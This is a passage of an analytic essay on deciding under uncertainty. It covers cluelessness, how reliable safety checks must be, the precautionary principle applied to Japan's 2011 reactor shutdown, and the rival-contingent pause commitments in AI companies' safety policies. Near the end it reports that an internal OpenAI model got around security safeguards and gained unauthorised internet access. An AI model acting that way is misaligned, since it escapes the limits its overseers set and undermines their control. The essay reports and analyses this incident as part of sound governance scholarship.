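That answer depends on the 4 in front of (x − y)², which stands for how dangerous an imbalance is. If we replace the 4 with c, the best response to a rival that keeps all its weapons is y = 1 ÷ (1 + c).

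| Danger of imbalance, c | Best y when x = 0 | Value if y = 1 | Value if y = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 8.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 5 | 8 |

If c is below 1, giving up everything alone is better than giving up nothing, and if c is above 1, it is worse. Nobody has a way to measure c. Reasonable people could put it above or below 1, and they would then recommend opposite policies even if they all did the arithmetic correctly.

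A full calculation would also have to include many more than two factors. With ten factors there are 45 pairs that might interact, and with twenty there are 190, before counting interactions among three or more. Someone must estimate how strongly each pair interacts, often for combinations that have never occurred. The calculation also needs a prediction of how other people will respond, and they may be trying to predict the calculation. Hammerton and Patra similarly point out that people ranking options wouldn't need to approximate if they knew exactly how an option's features determine its value, but that in realistic cases they rarely know this.

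A more modest version of the reply is that decision-makers should look for the largest side effects and count those. This is good advice, and someone in Tokyo in 2011 could have foreseen that frail people would suffer if they used less heating and cooling. But a partial calculation can mislead in the same way as a partial ideal, because counting one more effect doesn't guarantee a more accurate total. Counting deaths from high prices makes the shutdown look bad, adding the deaths that He and Tanaka attribute to the campaigns makes it look much worse, and adding the accidents it prevented might make it look justified.

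The calculation also has to be ready in time for the decision. Japan stopped its reactors within 14 months of the accident, but these two studies appeared ten and twelve years after it. They were possible only because the shutdown had happened and affected some regions more than others.

Even with the studies, we lack the most important number, which is how much the shutdown reduced the chance of a second major accident. Suppose that the shutdown caused 4,500 deaths in four years and that a second accident would have killed 10,000 people. Judged by deaths alone, the shutdown was worthwhile only if it removed more than a 45% chance of such an accident in those years. If the accident would have killed a million people, the threshold would be only 0.45%. Japan's regulators, who had just seen a plant they had licensed melt down, had no reliable way to tell whether the actual chance was above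 or below 0.45%.

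## When nobody knows whether other things are equal

Japan's regulators had to decide without knowing the most important number. People in that position often say "other things being equal" when they mean only that they know of no difference.

Suppose a traveller can cross a strait on either of two ferries, and the morning ferry is cheaper. "Other things being equal, take the cheaper ferry" is sensible advice. She might think it applies because she believes any of these claims:

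- The ferries are equally safe.
- They are equally safe in expectation, meaning that on her evidence each is as likely to sink as the other.
- She knows of no difference in their safety.

If a mechanic tells someone choosing between two ferries that exactly one has a cracked hull, but not which, she is certain that the ferries differ, yet they are still equal in expectation. If she has never asked about either ferry, she knows of no difference, but today's newspaper may report that the morning ferry failed its inspection.

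These claims are easy to confuse because they often lead to the same choice. Even after the mechanic's warning, the traveller has no reason to pay more for the afternoon ferry. But she now has a strong reason to find out which hull is cracked, or to stay at home. She would have neither reason if she knew both hulls were sound.

### The principle of indifference

People use the principle of indifference to move from "I know of no difference" to "equal in expectation." Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), states the principle roughly as follows. If several possibilities exclude one another, and you have no more reason to believe one than another, you should give them equal probabilities. For example, if you know only that someone is about to flip a coin, you should give heads a probability of ½.

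The principle contradicts itself when there are several ways to divide up the possibilities. In Greaves's example, someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and each book has a cover of a single colour. The principle gives red a probability of ½ if the possibilities are divided into "red" and "not red", but 1/10 if they are divided into ten colours.

The same problem affects estimates of disasters. Suppose engineers can say only that a type of reactor will have a serious accident between once in 10 years and once in 1,000 years. How likely is it that accidents happen more than once a century?

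| What the analyst treats as equally likely | Calculation | Chance of more than one accident a century |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every number of years between accidents, from 10 to 1,000 | (100 − 10) ÷ (1,000 − 10) | 9% |
| Every yearly accident rate, from 0.001 to 0.1 | (0.1 − 0.01) ÷ (0.1 − 0.001) | 91% |

Both analysts have the same evidence, and neither has favoured any possibility on purpose.

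Many philosophers have abandoned the principle because of such contradictions, but Greaves thinks this goes too far. She argues that anyone who learns from a medical trial has to start with some probabilities, and that statisticians usually start by spreading them evenly. She concludes that some restricted version of the principle must be true, although nobody yet knows how to state it. Elinor Mason's *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) similarly argues that we can't defend the principle independently but that practical rationality can't do without it. Relying on the principle is reasonable for coins, but it doesn't help the engineers, because neither way of dividing up the possibilities is obviously the natural one.

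### Do the unknown effects cancel out?

In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), the philosopher James Lenman used our ignorance to attack consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences determine whether it is right. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) set out his argument in steps, which come down to these:

1. Many important acts, such as killing someone, affect who will exist in future. So do many trivial acts, less directly.
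2. The effects of such acts spread through history in ways nobody can trace, and the effects we can foresee are tiny by comparison.
3. If only an act's actual consequences make it right or wrong, we can hardly ever tell which it is, even when the act is Hitler's starting the Holocaust.
4. We can tell that Hitler acted wrongly.
5. So consequentialism is false.

Greaves shows how a trivial act can have such effects. In her example, she stops on her way home to help an old lady across the road, which delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and even that short a delay is enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is then born, and everything that child does is partly a result of her stopping.

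Any theory that gives consequences some weight faces the same difficulty. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that it also threatens theories with a strict duty not to cause harm, because almost anything we do will eventually lead to somebody being harmed, so such a duty might forbid us to do anything.

If Greaves is right about the children, the effects of an act grow with time rather than fade, as G. E. Moore suggested they do. We also can't assume that the good and bad effects will cancel out. Suppose an act has 100 unknown effects, each equally likely to add or subtract 1 unit of good. On average, the total will be about 8 units away from zero. With 10,000 effects, it will be about 80 units away. Greaves therefore accepts that other things are almost never equal.

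Greaves replies to Lenman that other things can still be equal in expectation. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. The two stories should have the same probability, so together they make no difference to the expected value of helping (the probability-weighted average value of its possible outcomes), and only the foreseeable effects remain. Greaves calls this "simple" cluelessness.

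The stories don't match quite as exactly as this suggests. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, points out that someone who helps the lady is more likely to be her friend five years later, or to have fallen in love with her son. He proposes a looser test, under which cluelessness is simple if we have no reason to think that one act's unforeseeable effects would systematically tend to be much better than the other's.

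Lenman anticipated an appeal to expected value, and called it "a sophistry" to treat an expected value of zero that reflects ignorance like one that reflects knowledge. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies, in a post also called *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, that the two zeros can matter differently without requiring different acts. He imagines a magic box that will either cause or prevent a future holocaust if you open it, and you have no idea which. You have no more reason to open it than to leave it shut, but you should care a lot about which it would do and badly want more information.

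Chappell's reply works as long as nobody can find out more. Usually somebody can, and then the difference between the two zeros affects what we should do. Further study of two options is pointless if we know they are equal, but it may be very valuable if we are merely ignorant, and its value rises with the stakes.

### Reasons on both sides that nobody can weigh

Greaves thinks other cases are harder. In "complex" cluelessness, we have specific reasons to think that one act would have better unforeseeable effects, specific reasons to think that the other would, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is giving money for bednets that protect children from malaria. Charity evaluators count the deaths that the nets prevent, but saving children also affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments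 aren't symmetrical, so the principle of indifference doesn't apply, and the fact that they are inconclusive is no reason to give each side a probability of exactly ½.

Greaves counts any large-scale government policy decision as complex, including whether to go to war and whether to raise taxes for schools. Japan's reactor shutdown involved both kinds of cluelessness. It changed people's daily routines and so changed which children were conceived, but regulators could ignore this because they had no reason to expect those children to be better or worse people. Other effects were harder to dismiss. Burning more coal and gas worsens air pollution and climate change. Losing nuclear power might have led the country to build more solar and wind power, and operators of idle reactors might have lost the skills needed to restart them safely. These effects differ in size and in the evidence for them,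 and none has a counterpart that cancels it.

Friederich offers a way to tell which unknown effects deserve attention. A causal link is "sensitive" if small changes in circumstances would break it and "insensitive" otherwise. Smoking causes cancer in people with very different lives, so that link is fairly insensitive. The link between helping an old lady and the birth of a particular child is sensitive because it depends on countless other details. Cluelessness is usually simple when all the links are sensitive, and usually complex when we have reason to suspect insensitive ones. Japan would have burned more fossil fuel after the shutdown under almost any conditions, so an official with limited time should study that effect first.

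Other philosophers disagree about how serious the problem is. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than she believes. But Cowen, in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism*, argues that some short-run benefits are large enough to justify acting even when long-run estimates are very uncertain. Greaves notes that choosing a job or deciding whether to have children also fits her definition of a complex case, and most people manage these decisions without despair.

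#### Deciding with a range of probabilities

A range of probabilities, instead of a single number, can represent complex cluelessness. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) adapts an example from Mogensen in which a donor chooses between bednets and a charity that grants wishes to critically ill children. The nets are worth 10 units to a child, and a wish is worth 1. Future people lose 100 units if the world's resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. If the donor pays for the wish, the chance that resources run out is 30%. Suppose that if she pays for the nets, the chance could be anything from 20% to 80%. The paper starts this range at 30%, but then the nets could never reduce the danger, so the donor wouldn't be clueless about which gift is better for future people.

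If p is the chance that resources run out after she pays for the nets, the expected values are

Wish: 1 − (0.3 × 100) + (0.7 × 50) = 6

Nets: 10 − 100p + 50(1 − p) = 60 − 150p

The value of the nets therefore ranges from 30 to −60, and the nets are better than the wish only if p is below 36%. Philosophers have proposed several rules for such cases, and the rules give different answers.

| Rule | What the donor should choose |
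| --- | --- |
| Settle on one best guess for p | The nets if the guess is below 36%, the wish if it is above |
| Reject an option only if another is better for every p in the range | Either |
| Set aside the people for whom it is unclear which option is better | The nets, by 10 to 1 |
| Compare the midpoints of the two ranges | The wish, by 6 to −15 |

The rule that permits either gift is called "maximality". Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, argues that this rule is plausible but in tension with many of the priorities proposed by effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their resources.

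Kollin and colleagues defend versions of the rule that sets people aside, which they call "bracketing". It matches the common intuition that we should act on the effects we understand. But here it ignores future people because the effects on them are hardest to judge, even though they have much more at stake than either child. Bracketing can also rank three options in a circle, with each better than the next. Kollin and colleagues reply that a version suited to sequences of choices still prevents a person from giving up value for nothing.

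Comparing midpoints is one of the proposals from an August 2026 competition on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. The competition invited replies to an argument by Anthony DiGiovanni, one of Kollin's co-authors. He argues that many possible consequences of our acts haven't occurred to us in any detail, and that we understand the rest too coarsely to say which act has the best consequences overall. If he is right, impartial concern for everyone's good never justifies preferring one act to another. The argument doesn't affect duties with other sources, so Morty should still help the child.

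Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, describe the winning essays. Elliott Thornley, who came first, argued that we can at least rule out options that are best for no probability in the range, and then choose one that is uniquely best for some probability. In the donation case this rules out nothing, because each gift is best for some probability in the range. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, admired the argument but thought being best on one estimate is weak support for an option, since it may look terrible on another. Magnus Vinding, who wrote the essay about midpoints, proposed that one option can be better than another to a degree. Clifton and his fellow judges, DiGiovanni and Mogensen, said the essays had not significantly changed their minds.

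*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) treats unawareness as a lack of time to work out what the facts we already know imply. On this model, we can estimate how much we are probably missing and keep thinking until we have reduced it. The model seems right for a chess player or an engineer checking a design, but someone facing a new disease also lacks facts, so she needs tests as well as time.

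### How reliable must a check be?

A decision-maker who can't weigh the unknowns may be able to run a test, and the stakes determine how reliable the test must be. Suppose proceeding gains 1 unit if conditions are equal and loses 100 if they are not, while holding back gains and loses nothing. Before any test, there is a 10% chance that conditions are not equal. Proceeding without a test has an expected value of

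(0.9 × 1) − (0.1 × 100) = −9.1

so it is a bad idea. Now suppose there is a check that gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether conditions are equal or not, and the plan is to proceed only if it reports that they are equal.

1. Conditions are equal and the check confirms it in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases.
2. Conditions are unequal and the check misses this in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases.
3. The expected value of the plan is (0.81 × 1) − (0.01 × 100) = −0.19.

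Suppose there is a 90% chance that other things are equal, and that proceeding gains 1 if they are and loses 100 if they are not. If a check is right 90% of the time, a favourable report lowers the chance that they are unequal to about 1.2%, but it is still better to hold back. If the check is right 95% of the time, proceeding only after a favourable report has an expected value of (0.855 × 1) − (0.005 × 100) = 0.355, so it is justified.

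In general, if the check is right with probability a and the possible loss is L, the plan breaks even when 0.9a = 0.1 × (1 − a) × L.

| Possible loss | Accuracy needed | Errors allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 91.7% | 1 in 12 |
| 1,000 | 99.1% | 1 in 112 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9991% | 1 in 111,000 |

Each time the loss becomes ten times larger, we can tolerate only about a tenth as many errors from the check. The same report can therefore be reliable enough for a small decision but not for a large one.

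Nearly all the harm comes from missed dangers rather than false alarms. With a possible loss of 100, a check that misses only 1 danger in 100 but raises a false alarm in half of all safe cases has an expected value of (0.9 × 0.5) − (0.1 × 0.01 × 100) = 0.35, almost as good as the check that is right 95% of the time. So "95% accurate" is a poor description of a safety test unless it comes with the rate of missed dangers.

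A second check can justify proceeding when one check alone can't. If two checks are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, proceeding only when both are favourable has an expected value of (0.9 × 0.81) − (0.1 × 0.01 × 100) = 0.629. But if both rely on the same mistaken assumption, they will miss the same dangers, and the second adds nothing.

The model's main weakness is that nobody knows how accurate the check is. To give 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 danger in 112, the check would have to catch all of about 335 real dangers in a test. A catastrophe that has never happened provides no such cases. AI companies face this difficulty when they write down what evidence they need before releasing a model. Doubt about the check also lowers its value. If there is an 80% chance that the check is right 95% of the time and a 20% chance that it is no better than a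 coin toss, its overall accuracy is 86%, which is too low even for a loss of 100.

The 10% starting chance is also a guess. For a loss of 100, a check barely better than a coin toss would be enough if the starting chance were 1%, but the check would have to be right 99% of the time if it were 50%. The two reactor analysts' estimates were further apart than 1% and 50%.

The model also leaves out the option of waiting. If a check that is right 99% of the time will be available next year, waiting for it has an expected value of 0.791, compared with 0.355 for relying on the 95% check today. Waiting is therefore better unless the delay reduces its expected value by more than 0.436. This option matters most when the loss can't be reversed, because waiting preserves the choice to proceed later, which may not be possible to undo. The model contains only gains and losses, so it has no limit on how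 much risk one may impose on innocent people.

### The precautionary principle

When nobody can run a good enough check in time, someone still has to decide what happens in the meantime. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for making that decision. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", it bars governments from citing gaps in the science as a reason to postpone cost-effective steps to protect the environment.

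This rule rejects only one argument for delay. A government may still postpone a measure because the threat is minor or the measure costs too much. The rule also doesn't treat doubt as proof of danger, so it is compatible with the International Court of Justice's view that uncertainty about the Danube dams could not by itself establish a peril. The preamble of the Convention on Biological Diversity, as quoted in the convention's *Marine and Coastal Biodiversity*, uses nearly the same words about threats to species and habitats, but has "should" where the Rio Declaration has "shall". Canada put the Rio wording about certainty into its environmental protection act, according to parliamentary committee testimony published by openparliament.ca.

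Stronger versions require action. A group of scientists, lawyers and activists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 declared that people should take precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. They also placed the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything, including the precautions they recommend. Japan's reactors illustrate his objection. Running them might have caused a disaster, and stopping them might have killed thousands of people through higher heating prices and power-saving campaigns, so the principle forbids both. Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this because they look at only some of the risks, usually the vivid or unfamiliar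 ones.

Part of the objection relies on setting the standard of evidence too low. If a bare possibility of disaster is enough, anyone can invent a story in which a precaution leads to a war, and an equally good one in which the lack of the precaution does. Greaves's reasoning about simple cluelessness lets us ignore both stories. We can't ignore the deaths from the shutdown in the same way, because there is specific evidence for them.

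The philosopher Daniel Steel replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that any version of the principle must specify how serious the harm and how good the evidence have to be, and that we should use only a version that doesn't also rule out the precaution it recommends. Suppose Japan's version covered any credible threat of a thousand deaths. It would forbid both running the reactors and stopping them, so Japan could not use it. A version that covered only credible threats of making a whole region uninhabitable would support the shutdown without forbidding it. Steel also says that if two precautions are equally effective, we should choose the one with smaller drawbacks, which would favour a shutdown that came with help for old people's heating.

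This answers the charge of incoherence, but the answer depends heavily on where one sets the level of harm. A supporter of nuclear power could choose a version of the principle concerned with deaths from cold, heat and air pollution, and just as consistently reach the opposite result. The principle needs a separate argument for its threshold, as threshold deontology does.

Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) restricts the principle to cases where we have no reliable probabilities, some options have realistic and unacceptable worst outcomes, and we care little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees. Under these conditions, choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome seems clearly reasonable. The conditions hold for a cosmetics company deciding whether to delay a new face cream that might cause birth defects, if the risk has not been measured. They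 did not hold for Japan in 2011, because people care about heating in winter and stopping the reactors had unacceptable outcomes of its own.

Sunstein himself later defended narrower principles for catastrophic and irreversible harms. But irreversibility doesn't break the deadlock over the reactors, because a shutdown can do permanent harm just as a meltdown can. Japan has restarted some of its reactors since the shutdown, but that did nothing for the people who had already died. A government that stops its reactors as a precaution therefore has to use the time to find out how dangerous they are, and meanwhile has to look after the people the delay harms.

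## AI safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

AI companies say they have to worry that if they stop work as a precaution, a careless competitor will build the same systems faster, and some have written this concern into their safety policies. A government that stops its reactors as a precaution doesn't face that problem.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted AI models into levels by how much harm they could help cause, and listed the protections each level required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the commitment not to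 train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

The promise to pause came with an exception from the start. In the 2023 text, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A footnote added in October 2024 widened the exception. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because it would then be adding little to the risk. In that case it would also admit how large the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

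Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, reversed the default. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI that could do the work of top research teams, its own plans include logging and analysing all critical work on its models. Anthropic recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry, under which each developer would make a strong argument that its models won't make even users backed by powerful states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes of its industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

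It replaces the old promise with "competitor-contingent" commitments, which are promises of restraint that apply only if rivals are in a stated position or behave in a stated way.

### Why a lone pause might make things worse

Anthropic's argument for the change has four steps.

1. What matters to society is the total risk from all AI developers.
2. If one developer pauses to improve its safeguards, others may carry on with weaker ones.
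3. The least careful developers then set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public.
4. So a lone pause could leave the world less safe.

Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

The argument has the same form as the arms example, in which one side's complete disarmament made the outcome worse because the other side kept its weapons. Whether it succeeds depends on what the pause does to the rivals. Suppose Anthropic's next model carries a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe and a rival's model carries an independent chance of 6%. If both companies go ahead, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

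1 − (0.96 × 0.94) = 0.0976, or 9.76%.

If Anthropic pauses, only the rival's risk remains. The pause therefore makes the world less safe only if it raises the rival's risk from 6% to more than 9.76%. That could happen if the rival had been relying on Anthropic's safety research, or had been careful mainly to match Anthropic's reputation.

A pause by a leading AI company could also slow its rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), grants in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead "accelerates the field", although he thinks a leading company can also pull the others towards better safety practices. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws its competitors into a race to superintelligence along with the race to be responsible, and that its idea of responsible practice is still far from adequate.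 If he is right, a pause by Anthropic would also reduce the risk from its rivals by slowing them.

Anthropic's own risk also matters. If its model carried a 20% chance of catastrophe instead of 4%, the combined risk would be 24.8%, and a pause would do net harm only if it quadrupled the rival's risk. The argument against a unilateral pause is therefore weakest when Anthropic's safeguards are furthest behind, which is when the 2023 promise would have mattered most.

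Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and partly because he believes AI can be built safely. But he adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He doesn't make stopping conditional on what rivals do, so he seems to accept that halting alone is not always worse than carrying on.

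### The three scenarios

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out its commitments about rivals in Appendix A. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December, still lists it as current.

| Scenario | What the evidence must show | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
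| Competitors are careful | There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make such an argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, with no promise to delay |

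The first two rows depend on the term "highly capable". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the company were to "observe or expect" AI progress at double its earlier rate, with automation as a plausible cause.

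Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, a year at the doubled rate multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81.

The promise in the first row can't last longer than the lead. If Anthropic were four months ahead and stopped, its rivals would catch up in about four months, and it could then resume without the strong argument it had been waiting for. The standard in the second row depends on how well rivals do. If all of them could make strong arguments, Anthropic would have to do at least as well. The qualifier "as far as we can tell" allows for honest mistakes about what they are doing.

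### When one rival is careful and another isn't

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to develop highly capable models, and only one of the rivals has a convincing argument that its model is safe. Anthropic isn't in the lead, since both rivals will soon have such a model, and not all of its competitors are careful, so neither commitment to delay applies. If the careful rival has a safeguard that Anthropic could easily copy, Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to do so, but it may continue with its own model in the meantime.

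One careless company near the front of the field is enough to release Anthropic from its strictest promises, however many careful rivals there are. A pause can still lower the total risk, though a defender can say the release is the point of the policy, since a delay can't prevent a catastrophe that somebody else is about to cause. In the example above, with risks of 4% and 6%, a pause lowers the total from 9.76% to 6% unless it makes the rival more dangerous. In the mixed case, Appendix A in effect settles that question in favour of carrying on.

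Anthropic has left itself some room to be stricter than its commitments. The appendix doesn't rule out other cautionary steps, and the company writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" to improve its models' safety in cases the scenarios don't cover. According to the changelog, it clarified this point in April 2026, in version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A duty to consider pausing is much weaker than a duty to pause, but it does mean that Anthropic needs a reason to carry on in the mixed case.

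A lack of evidence about rivals has the same effect on the commitment as a careless rival. Anthropic says it will often "not have enough information" to tell whether a scenario applies, and that it will then use its best judgement. This is likely to be the usual situation, because companies keep their training methods and security arrangements secret.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that there are four relevant rivals, all of them careful, and that Anthropic has an independent 50% chance of obtaining strong evidence about each one. It will have strong evidence about all four only 1 time in 16. In the other 15 cases, its commitment won't apply, even though the rivals' actual conduct means it should.

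Anthropic has also moved the burden of proof. Under the earlier policy, the company could not proceed unless it had shown that its safeguards were adequate. Under Appendix A, it has promised to delay only if somebody can show that its rivals are far behind or careful. In the example about checking whether conditions are equal, the case for holding back when in doubt grows stronger as the possible loss increases. Anthropic can reply that a needless pause could also be disastrous, if a reckless company used the time to take the lead. That is a reason to weigh both mistakes, but it would justify the present rule only if a needless pause were usually worse than wrongly going ahead.

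### OpenAI's clause and others

OpenAI wrote a clause with the opposite default. Under the Preparedness Framework it published in April 2025, it may relax its own safety requirements, subject to four conditions, if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

1. It must rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed.
2. It must publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
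3. It must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The table compares the defaults.

| Policy | Default | What displaces it | If nobody knows what rivals are doing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Adequate safeguards or a pause | A rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent protections | The promise to pause stands |
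| OpenAI, April 2025 | The required safeguards | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | The requirements stand |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | No promise to delay | Clear evidence that Anthropic leads, or strong evidence that all relevant rivals are careful | There is still no promise to delay |

Of the two current clauses, OpenAI's is stricter when evidence is missing. But one careless rival is enough to trigger it, and the limits on the company then come mostly from the last two conditions. The fourth condition is easy to meet if the rival has almost no safeguards. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, a company at 8 with a rival at 2 could drop to 3 and still meet it.

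The third condition is the more serious restraint, but like any limit applied to small risks one at a time, it can miss their total, as with the two skiers. Five companies could each judge that adding one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe is not a meaningful increase, and together they would add about five points.

Google DeepMind wrote in its framework of February 2025 that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's framework of the same month made the comparison with rivals part of its risk threshold. A model counted as critically dangerous only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes Meta had listed. If a rival had already released an equally capable model, Meta's own might no longer meet that threshold, and Meta wouldn't need an exception.

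No company appears to have announced using such a clause. If OpenAI used one, outsiders should be able to tell, because OpenAI has promised to acknowledge it. Anthropic has partly equivalent rules. If it judges the industry's risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by comparing its own risks with those other companies already impose, its regular Risk Report must describe the competition and explain how it affected the decision. If the comparison played a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect its public mission, must approve the report. Companies can also take account of rivals without invoking any clause, for example by setting a threshold slightly higher than they otherwise would, which outsiders would find very hard to detect.

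### A promise its author can rewrite

Critics of version 3.0 object more to the fact that the policy changed than to what the new version says. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that it broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Ordinary promises help explain the complaint. Morty's friend can release him from his promise to be at the station, but Morty can't release himself. Anthropic can release itself, because its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes and its board approves them after consulting the trust. Between September 2023 and July 2026 the company issued nine versions of the policy, five of them in 2026.

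The footnote of October 2024 is a partial defence, since anyone who read the whole policy knew that Anthropic might lower its requirements because of a rival. But the footnote applied only if a rival had passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, or was about to. When Anthropic changed the policy in February 2026, it didn't say that this condition had been met. It was anticipating a situation that, in its own words, "has not yet arisen", so the old exception doesn't explain the change, whether or not the new policy is better.

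Defenders argue that the company would not have kept an unconditional promise. Its leaders believed that stopping alone could make the world less safe, so they would have had a strong motive to break the promise, or to conclude that no model had reached the level at which it applied. Outsiders would then have relied on a promise that the company would not keep. If so, it was more honest to announce the change before a crisis than during one.

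This is a good defence of the disclosure but a weaker defence of the change, because a promise that would be hard to keep can still expose a company to criticism for breaking it. Employees, customers and journalists could have pointed to the plain wording of the old commitment, but now they have to argue about whether there is strong evidence about every competitor. And if the old commitment was outweighed rather than cancelled, Anthropic still owes something to the people who relied on it, beginning with an explanation. It gave one in the policy and in its announcement, where it said that two years of experience had taught it about the policy's benefits and shortcomings (Anthropic, 2026).

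The change also matters to other companies. GovAI notes that frameworks of this kind have served as a foundation for regulation, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The current version has fewer firm duties for legislators to borrow than the 2023 version did.

Conditional promises have one advantage over unconditional ones, in that they reward rivals for being careful. If every leading company adopted Anthropic's commitment about careful competitors, any company that considered cutting corners would know that the others might stop holding back too. But every company could also keep this promise while none of them was careful, since no company's condition would be met. Such commitments can help preserve good conduct once it exists, but at least one company has to start without waiting for the others.

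### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

In its public share offering documents, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. On 10 November 2026 it told investors that it had met it. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the safety documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

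Whether Appendix A applies here depends first on the words "will imminently develop a highly capable model". Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.2 isn't such a model. It expects its future models to double the pace of progress, so it presumably expects to build one, but it hasn't said how soon. A cautious reader would treat this half of the first scenario as met or nearly met.

The other half of the condition very probably isn't met. Anthropic would need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and Amodei himself says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter summary of the second essay, Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The scenario about careful competitors fails as well. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026), reports that in September OpenAI postponed training its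 most powerful models after an internal model had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The delay is a sign of care, but the incident makes it hard to claim strong evidence that OpenAI has catastrophic risk contained. Anthropic would need equally strong evidence about every other competitor close to the threshold, including any in China.

Anthropic can reach the threshold it considers most serious without Appendix A requiring a delay. The obligations that follow are mostly to disclose information. If a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and omits information that matters to judging the risk, at least one outside reviewer must see a much fuller version and publish an assessment.

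The clause is also largely self-judging, because the company decides when it has crossed the threshold. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and has had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If they had, Anthropic recognised the crossing about four months late. Nothing in Appendix A would have changed in the meantime, because a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it is.

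The definition has changed too. In February the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic revised the test in April and again in July. Suppose that without AI tools, progress would have slowed from a factor of 9 a year to a factor of 3, and that AI tools have kept it at 9. AI is then doubling the rate, since 9 is 3 × 3, but progress is no faster than before. In July Anthropic clarified that this doesn't count, because such a trend might simply continue instead of speeding up. That is a sensible reading of the threshold's purpose, and the company openly says it has found the idea hard to define. Still, each revision also changes when the commitments about rivals can apply.

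### Slowing down without waiting

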